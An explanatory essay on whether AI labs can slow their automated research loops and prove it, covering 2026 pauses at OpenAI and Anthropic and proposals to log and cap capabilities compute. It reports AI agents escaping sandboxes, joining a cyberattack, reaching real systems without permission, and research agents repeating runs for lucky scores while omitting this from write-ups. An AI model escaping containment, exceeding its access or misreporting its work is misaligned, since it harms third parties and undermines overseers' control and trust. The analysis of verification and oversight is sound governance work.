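# Can an AI lab slow its own automated research, and prove that it did?

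## How AI research becomes a loop, and what slowing it would mean

AI labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the most capable AI models and now use those models to build the next ones. A model writes the code for an experiment, monitors the run and helps interpret the result. The stronger model that eventually results then does the same work for its own successor. This cycle is the automated research loop. Its complete form, in which AI systems design and build their successors with no human help, is called recursive self-improvement.

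In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of a July 2025 workshop with people from the labs, government, universities and civil society, quotes Good and gives two reasons for concern that apply well short of his scenario. People understand and control less of the research as machines do more of it, and everyone has less time to react to what it produces. In 2026 several labs said they would slow their automated research, or briefly stopped parts of it. Whether a lab can slow this research is a separate question from whether outsiders could know that it had, since a lab might succeed and still have no way to show it.

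### Once round the loop

A turn of the loop starts with an idea, say, that a different mixture of training text would produce a better language model. A person or a model writes the code to try it. The lab tests the idea on small models first, because these are cheap and most ideas fail. The usual yardstick at this point comes from pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. (Perplexity, a figure common in research papers, expresses the same quantity.)

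Ideas that survive go into a large training run, which occupies many chips for a long time. Reinforcement learning follows pretraining and rewards the model for succeeding at tasks such as repairing software. Throughout training, the lab saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and it can stop and test the model at each one. The tests are mostly benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with known answers. A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score; the research group Epoch AI publishes one, and Anthropic keeps an internal version.

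Then the lab puts the new model to work. Toner and colleagues report that researchers commonly start using new models before their public release. One lab employee at their workshop was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which future models would train. Models also filter training data and grade other models' answers at very large scale. This help completes the loop by letting staff reach the next idea sooner.

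This process has four inputs: compute, algorithms, data and labour. Compute is computing power, which labs and outside analysts often count in GPU-hours, one AI chip running for one hour. Algorithms are the methods of training, and better ones produce an equally good model with less compute. Data now includes practice tasks and machine-written text as well as writing by people. Labour is partly human and partly AI, and the AI part also runs on chips. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the coding-agent bills of the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers at up to $23,000 a day. Emberson found that the researchers' usage, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was doubling roughly every month (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). Labs therefore need compute both to train and test models and to run the agents that do the research.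 If a lab limited only the compute for training and testing, its AI workforce could still grow.

A throttle is any limit that a lab sets on its own loop to make it run slower than it could. The target is capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more capable, including work that also serves safety. A throttle can act at several places:

| Place on the loop | What the lab limits | What a rule might look like |
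|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | How many run, and how large | A monthly quota of experiments for each team |
| Experiments, training and agents together | How much compute goes to capabilities research | A ceiling in GPU-hours, or a fixed share of the lab's chips |
| Large training run | Which runs may start, or continue past a checkpoint | Training stops when a capabilities index reaches a stated level |
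| Internal use | Which models may do research | A new model stays out of capabilities research for a fixed number of weeks |

The last rule is a waiting period. The one above it is a gate, which means the model may not move to its next stage until a stated condition is met. Labs already publish related policies, called safety frameworks, that list which capabilities trigger particular safeguards.

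### How much of the loop AI ran by late 2026

The fullest account from inside a lab is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. As of May, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic qualifies nearly every such figure. It says the eightfold rise "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity. In a March poll, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that the newest model let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

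Even if a fourfold gain in one kind of work is real, it would not make research as a whole four times faster. Suppose that coding and running experiments take up 80 days of a 100-day project, and that agents do this part ten times faster. The project then takes 28 days, about 3.6 times faster than before. Even if agents did their part instantly, the other 20 days of work would remain, so the project could be at most five times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, as human review became the bottleneck once Claude was producing so much code.

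The remaining 20 days consist largely of choosing what to try and judging the results. The evidence that AI can do this well is weaker. Anthropic selected 129 moments from real research sessions because the researcher had gone off course, then showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. By April 2026, another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the human's move was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

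Its most striking experiment has a similar limit. Anthropic gave a team of agents an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

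OpenAI describes a comparable division of labour. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. By October, OpenAI's agents were completing without human help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI's estimates varied widely by task, with 79% success for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users.

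Google DeepMind gave the most reserved account. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some components are automated while humans remain involved. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to the news site Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." from the same month. This is consistent with the figure in The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, since a model can write most of a change that a person has directed and reviewed. The share of AI-written code is therefore weak evidence of who is running the research.

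An outside test supports this. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two frontier models to do a whole research project alone, inventing a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of 100 chips for 30 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better, achieving at most 15% of the human method's gains after the testers allowed for its slower training and excluded gains from repeated runs. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still fell short of its results, so models had difficulty carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one. This is a single task, and both labs have released stronger models since. Still, by late 2026 AI was doing much of the coding and running of experiments in the middle of the loop, while people still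 handled the two ends.

### Slower than what?

A pause stops a defined activity, such as all training runs above a certain size between two dates. A slowdown lets the activity continue at a reduced rate. The difference matters for proof because a pause allows none of the activity, so any run above that size between those dates is a breach. Even so, Anthropic notes that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

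Slowing research is also different from slowing releases. Because labs use new models internally first, a lab can withhold a model from the public for months while using it full time to develop its successor. This looks like restraint from outside, even though the loop may be running at full speed. A lab might also cut back its research sharply but keep releasing models it finished earlier. During either kind of slowdown, a stock of unused compute, algorithms or models, known as an overhang, can build up and produce a jump when the slowdown ends.

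A slowdown also has to be measured against a baseline, such as the lab's own past pace or the pace it could have kept without slowing, and the choice can change the result. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025. A lab in that position could cut its pace by a third and still be moving a third faster than it used to, which would count as a slowdown only against the second baseline.

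A throttle is defined relative to the pace the lab could have reached. That is the right comparison in principle, but nobody can observe that pace. A lab could forecast rapid progress, make ordinary progress and call the difference caution. A failed training run or a late chip delivery would produce the same progress curve as a deliberate limit.

Google DeepMind shows that even a lab's own baseline can be unclear. Its October report found no significant acceleration. In an interview that appeared on 29 November, the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave recursive self-improvement much of the credit for the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible, since the article uses the term loosely to mean AI that helps scientists build its successors, and such help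 can matter without changing the overall trend. But an outsider who wanted to know in December whether Google had slowed down would first have needed to establish whether its research had accelerated at all.

Public records of progress offer little help. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined the histories of several open optimisation contests, including contests to train a small language model (nanoGPT) and a small image classifier (CIFAR-10) as fast as possible. Language models contributed to both of those records, but none of the histories showed a clear change of slope by August 2026. If research inside the labs was accelerating, these records did not show it, and they might not show a slowdown either.

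The practical solution is to fix the baseline in advance, using something that can be counted. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) sorts the company's measures into inputs such as agent usage, process measures such as research activity, and outputs such as experiments run and a capabilities index. A promise about inputs, such as a monthly cap on GPU-hours, is the easiest to state and check, but inputs are the least direct measure of what people care about, which is how fast the models improve.

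### What a lab would have to prove, and to whom

To prove a slowdown, a lab has to show that its report of the computing power it used is both correct and complete. If the report lists ten million GPU-hours for capabilities research in a month, the meter readings should match. The total must also not leave out a second data centre, a rented cluster or a mislabelled project. Computing power that a lab uses but does not report to whoever checks it is called undeclared compute. An inspector can test correctness by examining what the lab has declared. Completeness is harder to test because the inspector has to search for things that nobody has pointed out, and may find nothing only because they looked in the wrong place.

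The agents that Owen and Bye tested gave a small example of the gap. When they struggled to make progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye judged that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", but a reader who trusted them would have believed in advances that did not exist. As agents run and record more of the experiments, some of the logs that a lab would offer as evidence will come from systems with this habit.

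Company disclosures have the same weakness on a larger scale. Toner and colleagues found that outside knowledge of automated research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Closer access helps only partly. METR could freely state its main conclusions about Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

How much proof is enough depends on who is asking, what they can already see, and what they would lose if the lab deceived them. A lab's own staff can see the job queue and would probably notice a busy cluster during a supposed pause, so they mostly need a clear rule and some assurance that no walled-off team is exempt from it. The public sees almost nothing and cannot check technical records, so it needs a measure it can understand and an independent party to confirm it. A resident evaluator, an outside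 assessor who works inside the lab with access close to an employee's, could fill that role. Governments may reward or punish a lab based on the answer, so they need records that would survive a legal challenge and the power to demand whatever the lab left out.

Rivals need stronger proof than any other audience. In a statement that Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduced in his newsletter, leading figures from the industry wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It says this condition is hard to meet because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, their inputs have many ordinary uses, and whoever carries on in secret could take the lead. A rival that relied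 on an accurate but incomplete report could fall behind before it discovered the omission. But labs are least willing to open their records to rivals. Anthropic said its redactions of METR's assessment removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

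## What labs paused or delayed in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and Anthropic paused some of its training environments. In September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. In November, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model until January.

Pressure to slow down had been building since July, when more than 1,100 employees of AI labs signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". That same month, thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, a sealed environment in which a lab tests unreleased models, and hundreds of them joined a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). The labs attributed their summer pauses to security incidents, but some people in the industry saw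 the pauses at both labs as a direct result of the letter, according to Fortune (2026). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the letter's phrase. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that labs must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He proposed resident evaluators at every frontier lab, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

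| | OpenAI, summer | Anthropic, summer | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that a coming model was dangerously good at hacking | Claude models reached real systems during security tests | An agent under test reached the internet without permission | No incident; a higher standard for the next model |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release; the largest planned run | Some training environments | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, and their use with tools | Pretraining of the next frontier model |
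| What went on | Smaller training runs and tests | Training in other environments | ChatGPT and the service for outside developers | Smaller-scale research; sales of current models |
| How long | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | Unclear | 20 September to 1 October | At least six weeks, to January |
| Condition for restarting | Stronger sandboxes and wider monitoring | Real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes | The gap closed, and further test attacks on the system | Anthropic's own satisfaction with its safety and security progress |
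| What an outsider could check | Nothing at the time; OpenAI announced the pause afterwards | Very little; Anthropic disclosed it on 1 September | The announcement, but not the stop | Very little, unless a resident evaluator reports on it |

### OpenAI's two-week pause

OpenAI disclosed its two-week summer pause on 18 August, after it had ended. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety framework. On 1 September the company concluded that Astra did reach that level, meaning that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*).

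The attack probably caused the pause, because Kahn dates the start of the pause to late July and OpenAI decided only on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level. That decision did make the conditions for restarting stricter, since OpenAI then required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools.

The two-week pause applied only to reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release. Straight after the attack, OpenAI also shut off its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed its workloads one at a time, letting each resume when it seemed safe. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, and OpenAI had given no start date. Many jobs involving Astra were also waiting to move to more secure systems, with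 priority for safety work and alignment work (the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend). OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and tests, partly to gather the evidence it wanted before the largest run.

The new safeguards may slow OpenAI's research more than the pause did. The company estimates that monitoring inference, or the running of a trained model, adds roughly 20% to the computing it requires. If OpenAI had no spare chips, a fully monitored workload would lose about a sixth of its output. Over a year, that is much more than the roughly 4% lost to two idle weeks. But OpenAI can compensate by buying more chips, and plenty of its research isn't monitored.

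### Anthropic's summer pauses

In the week of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But on 1 September, Anthropic disclosed that it had slowed some of its model development and testing after incidents of its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused some training environments to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

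Anthropic discovered the incidents when it reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. In three cases, Claude models had got out of a badly configured test network and into real systems, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies affected by the incidents had not noticed until Anthropic told them.

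Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams. Pretraining researchers took on safeguards and security work, and product teams stopped building new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria". Reassigning the pretraining researchers is the change most likely to slow the research loop, because they work directly on the next model. Product engineers mostly build things for customers, so Anthropic could reassign all of them and still train its next model on schedule.

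The two statements, made less than a month apart, are hard to reconcile. The pauses may have begun after the August statement, or Anthropic may not have counted pausing a few environments as slowing down. If the pauses had already begun, Anthropic was moving more slowly than it had told the public. Outsiders would have been no more able to spot this than the exaggerated restraint people usually worry about.

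Both companies asked METR to review their incidents. Those reviews could establish what the agents had done and why, but confirming that training had stopped is a separate task.

### OpenAI's stop in September

The broadest of the four stops followed an escape that OpenAI considered less serious than the earlier incidents. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent being tested on a search task found a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. 北京商报 reported that the company's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. The escape happened after OpenAI had rebuilt its defences, and Kahn concluded that the improvements had not been enough.

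This time OpenAI stopped evaluation as well as training. Micah Carroll, who leads its preparedness work on recursive self-improvement, wrote that "all inference" for the most capable models remained stopped. 北京商报 describes a narrower stop, covering only inference that involved tools. The difference matters little for the research loop, because a model without tools cannot run experiments. On either account, OpenAI's strongest models temporarily could not do most of the research work that agents do. The company's other models could presumably keep running, and its public products did.

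OpenAI set a clearer condition for restarting than it had in the summer. It would wait until it had "both validated that the gap is resolved and performed additional red-teaming" (attacking its own system to find further weaknesses). An inspector could have checked both tasks, but OpenAI judged for itself when they were done. It also abandoned the training run in which the escape took place and planned a new one with more alignment work built in. This lost OpenAI real progress because it could not resume from the last checkpoint.

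On 28 September, while the stop was in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Training resumed on 1 October. By November, OpenAI could halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Stopping quickly is therefore no longer much of a technical problem, at least for jobs connected to the system that halts them.

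Outsiders had trouble establishing when and why the pause began. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI decided to pause on Friday 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing how its agents had behaved on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI later said the pause began on 20 September, the day of the chatbot incident, and Carroll's word "remained" fits that date better. A reader of the AP story would have missed nearly half of the eleven-day pause and probably attributed it to the wrong incident.

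Outsiders can detect an AI agent's escape more easily than a pause in training. The research firm Transluce said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. Transluce could look for this evidence because an attack affects other people's computers. A pause in training leaves traces only on the lab's own machines, and OpenAI had no embedded assessors examining them at the time. OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, more than six weeks after training had resumed.

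OpenAI told the Associated Press that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

After the summer pauses, the pseudonymous commentator Roon urged the labs to act "proactively" next time, before anything went wrong, and Anthropic says it has since done so. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing on its own. The company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to gain time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever copies them has the model.) In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Amodei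 adds that no incident, and no credible concern about one, prompted the decision.

Amodei announced two other restraints in the same essay, and press coverage tended to merge them with the delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week pause in the release of a model. But in the passages Johnson quotes, Amodei describes a separate hold on the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic had improved the classifiers that detect misuse. He also says that Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while testing continued.

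These three measures act on different parts of the loop. The hold on releases does not necessarily slow research, while limiting internal use can slow it directly. Delaying pretraining postpones the next model but leaves the current ones in use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) makes clear that the delay covers this model's pretraining, not all of Anthropic's research and development. Smaller-scale research continued. The current models also stayed on sale to customers, as Rojas noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

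Changes in staffing may matter more than the delay. In recent months Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that do reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. By 30 November it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Unlike the delay, the earlier moves have no end date. Nolan doesn't give the size of the teams these people left, so it is hard to say how much of the company's research workforce has moved. Agents could also take over some of the coding and monitoring that these staff used to do.

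Anthropic has said less about what would end the delay than OpenAI did in September. Amodei wrote that the company could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". He said that alignment and the security of its model weights have to improve, but the coverage mentions no test score or audit that would determine whether they have. In the same essay, he announced an experimental 14-day waiting period before new frontier models may work on capabilities research, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

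The delay is also harder to confirm than a stop, because an outsider can't know that a run is six weeks late without knowing when it was due. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be spending the time and compute on their later training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside would blow the whistle on a deception that blatant. That is a fair point about outright lying, since many people work on a frontier training run and would know if it had quietly started in November. It is less reassuring about when the run was due, because schedules slip all the time and staff could honestly disagree about whether the run would have been ready by then.

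Unlike OpenAI during its two stops, Anthropic already had people inside the company who might be able to establish whether the delay happened. Johnson lists METR, SecureBio and Accenture as embedded evaluators with "employee-like access". They could compare the autumn planning documents with the cluster's job records. Neither Johnson nor Nolan mentions any of them confirming the delay.

### Did research slow down?

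A lab can stop an activity that it has named. OpenAI did so twice, once for its most capable models as a group, and discarded a training run in the process. Its competitors were only a few months ahead or behind at the time, so these cases are evidence against the view that commercial pressure makes every pause impossible.

These pauses and delays don't necessarily mean that research slowed down, and nobody appears to have measured whether it did. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not quantify the delays. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He was comparing the delay with the gap between labs, which doesn't show how much less research Anthropic did in those weeks.

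The available figures don't show whether the pauses and delays slowed research. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports the delay alongside METR's estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up, but that estimate dates from October, before the delay. The estimate does suggest that the summer pauses were too small to prevent a large acceleration, though it doesn't show whether they reduced it. The success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from March to October, a period that includes both of the company's stops, but the agents might have improved even faster without them.

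Pauses this short would be hard to detect in any measure of capability. A capabilities index moves mainly when a new model comes out, so a two-week delay can be hard to see between releases. Some of the effort also moves to other useful work. If Anthropic's researchers spend the six weeks to January running small experiments on training methods, the large run will start later but with better methods than it would have had in November, and the company will recover part of the lost time.

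Records of the research itself would be more informative. Weekly figures for experiments, agent usage and GPU-hours before, during and after a stop would show how much research activity dropped and how quickly it recovered.

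## The case for capping the computing power given to capabilities research

A lab can produce figures like these only if it logs what all of its chips are doing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that frontier labs keep such a log permanently and publish a summary checked by an outside auditor. Labs would then cut the share of compute that goes to capabilities research and use the freed chips to serve customers or do safety work.

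Dean and Larsen illustrate the shift with an example lab whose capabilities work falls from 66% of its compute to 20%:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that the lab later trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
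| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Of the 46 percentage points that the lab frees, 32 go to customers, 7 to the classifiers and 7 to research that does little for capabilities. Real labs may start from a different split. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 roughly equally between research and serving users. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the company's own allocation.

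Compute is an attractive target partly because people can count it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) cites the usual reasons: compute correlates with capability and risk, a lab can measure it early in a model's life, and outsiders can verify it. Research agents also run on chips, so a cap on all capabilities compute limits AI labour as well as experiments and training runs.

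Larsen and Dean, in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The estimate assumes research slows substantially when its compute falls. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, and would use it to set up a stronger regime. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any one detail.

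### Logging every job

Each lab would keep a database that accounts for every GPU-hour it uses. What goes into an entry depends on the kind of job:

| Field | Research job | Serving customers | Internal use of models | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Owner | Customer's key or login | Internal key | Owner |
| Type of chip, time window | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
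| Data | Code and datasets | Tokens | Tokens | Tokens |
| Transcript | No | Yes, with an exception | Yes, with an exception | Yes, with an exception |
| Whether it feeds into training | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Links to other entries | The agent that started it; jobs and agents it started | None | Research jobs it launched | Jobs it watches |

(Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The exception is for text that the lab has promised not to keep, an arrangement known as zero data retention.)

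The links matter most when agents launch the experiments. When a researcher asks a coding agent to test a new mixture of training text, the log records the agent's running time as internal use, with its transcript and a link to the training job it launches. The training job gets a separate entry, which lists its code and dataset and links back to the agent. If another model monitors the agent, the monitoring gets a third entry. Someone who finds a large training job in the log can trace it to the agent and read what the agent was trying to do. The name of the job's owner would be much less informative, since one person may have hundreds of agents at work.

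The training field addresses a different problem. A lab could serve a model to an outside company, let that company generate practice data with it, and then train on the results. The chips would nominally have been serving a customer. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 forerunner of the plan, proposed that labs agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data at all. Dean and Larsen would let the lab train on customer traffic, but would count the compute used to serve that traffic as capabilities compute.

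Labs write these logs themselves and could falsify them. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method would not withstand strong pressure to cheat.

### Counting different chips

Frontier labs use several kinds of chip, so a plain total of GPU-hours is a poor measure of computing power. Dean and Larsen would convert everything to one unit, such as the output of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes one way to do this, which is to divide a chip's specified number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. One of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips then counts as about 2.5 H100s, and Amazon's Trainium2 as about two-thirds of one.

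The sample database on Dean and Larsen's site includes a research job that used 96,000 GPU-hours on GB200s, or about 243,000 H100-hours at Epoch AI's ratio. The same number of hours on Trainium2 would equal only 63,000 H100-hours. If a cap applied to unconverted GPU-hours, a lab could meet it by giving its researchers the best chips and its customers the rest.

Conversion can't remove this problem entirely. A chip's rated speed may differ from its speed on a particular job, which also depends on memory, networking and software. A lab would still gain by doing research on whichever chips the official ratio undervalues. Dean and Larsen propose that labs publish their ratios so that others can at least recalculate the totals.

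The lab would also estimate its idle compute, meaning spare chips on standby, downtime, and new racks not yet in use. In the example, this is 7% of the total, nearly twice what the lab originally used for non-capabilities research. Without this estimate, the lab could publish a breakdown of its logged compute that left out many chips, and readers would have no reason to suspect it.

### What counts as capabilities research

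Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute as compute that improves capabilities at all, even if the same work also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and running models internally to help with any of these. AI classifiers and people would sort the jobs together.

They admit that they have no precise definition of capabilities research and that many cases will be hard to classify. They think the exact boundary matters little, as long as a lab can't get large capability gains from compute it labels as something else.

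Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, is one of the hard cases to classify. A team trying to understand why a model deceives its users might discover that a large part of the training data teaches the model almost nothing. If the pretraining team then drops that data, the safety project has made training more efficient. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, its compute should count towards the cap. But the lab has to classify the project for its next report, perhaps months before anyone knows what the project will find. So the classifier would have to judge what a project is likely to lead to.

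Testing jobs are similarly hard to classify. Another job in the sample database used 12,400 GPU-hours to run an evaluation script on a set of reinforcement learning environments. The job might be checking whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, which is safety work, or comparing two checkpoints to see which one codes better, which is capabilities research. The environments could also be used for training afterwards. The log would show which code and datasets the job used, but those could be the same in all three cases.

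Work that makes models cheaper to run is even harder to classify. Halving the cost of serving a model helps customers, so the lab could reasonably call it product development. But it also lets the lab's research agents do twice as much work on the same chips. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in August that such improvements would continue even if a lab had to devote all of its compute to customers. A cap in GPU-hours doesn't account for these improvements, so it allows more research as the lab's software improves.

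In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) offer three tests for a good definition. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, and should still do so when labs relabel their work to escape it. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to classify a given project. Westover and Sheffield note that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would pass all three tests. They want a narrower definition so that labs can use the remaining compute for safety and can keep giving the public access to models, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

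In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work towards the cap than let real capabilities research escape it. They would also largely ignore work that needs little compute. These two rules settle much of the problem of how to classify interpretability research, since a small project wouldn't need a ruling and a large one with doubtful effects would count towards the cap.

The cap can restrict safety research. A safety experiment on a full-scale model uses a lot of compute and is quite likely to teach the lab something about training. If it counts as capabilities work, the safety team has to compete with the pretraining team for the 20%. The safety work that most resembles frontier training would then be the hardest to fit under the cap, though it may be the most useful for making frontier models safe.

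The AI Futures Project's August plan avoided drawing the line between safety and capabilities research. It would have required labs to spend a minimum share of compute, eventually about 25%, on safety research whose code and results they publish. A lab that used this compute for capabilities research would pay for all of the work but share the benefits with its rivals. However, labs might keep their best production code out of the safety experiments for fear of leaking it, which would make the research less relevant. The AI Futures Project suggested starting at 5% and letting labs keep some approved secrets.

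### Publishing the allocation

Dean and Larsen suggest that labs publish their allocation every two weeks. Each report would explain how the lab and its auditor made the estimate, list the discrepancies they could not resolve, and give an error rate. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the lab had classified as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to appear.

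Sampling projects in proportion to the compute they use makes a big project hard to hide. If the lab makes 30 independent draws for each report, a project that uses a tenth of the non-capabilities compute has a 96% chance of appearing in any one report. A project that uses 1% has only a 26% chance, but over a year it would almost certainly appear in at least one of the 26 reports. An outsider who reads that a "safety" project consists of testing new training algorithms could object. However, the lab writes the descriptions, so someone still has to compare them with the logs.

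Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry a penalty. They would first include the disclosures in the safety framework that labs publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Later they would move the figures into financial disclosures or another channel that carries real legal liability. They hope that a chief executive and board who could be liable for a false number would investigate the figures thoroughly themselves. This would help most if a team is hiding its work from management, and less if management is doing the hiding.

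The disclosures could be useful even if labs never adopted a cap. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost every way of slowing AI research depends on them. For example, if a lab promises to keep a new model out of research for some weeks, a checker has to know that none of the lab's chips are running that model for research, and that the lab has no undisclosed chips. A lab that promises to wait for approval before a big training run has to show that none of its chips, disclosed or not, have started the run early. The argument is strong on the question of proof, because a lab could break any of these promises on chips that nobody is monitoring.

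### A share, a fixed amount or a limit on each run

A cap expressed as a share of the fleet loosens in absolute terms whenever the lab adds chips. Take a lab with the equivalent of one million H100s, which triples its fleet every year:

| H100-equivalents | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 9,000,000 |
| Capabilities work with no cap (66%) | 660,000 | 1,980,000 | 5,940,000 |
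| Capabilities work under a 20% cap | 200,000 | 600,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Capabilities work under a fixed cap | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

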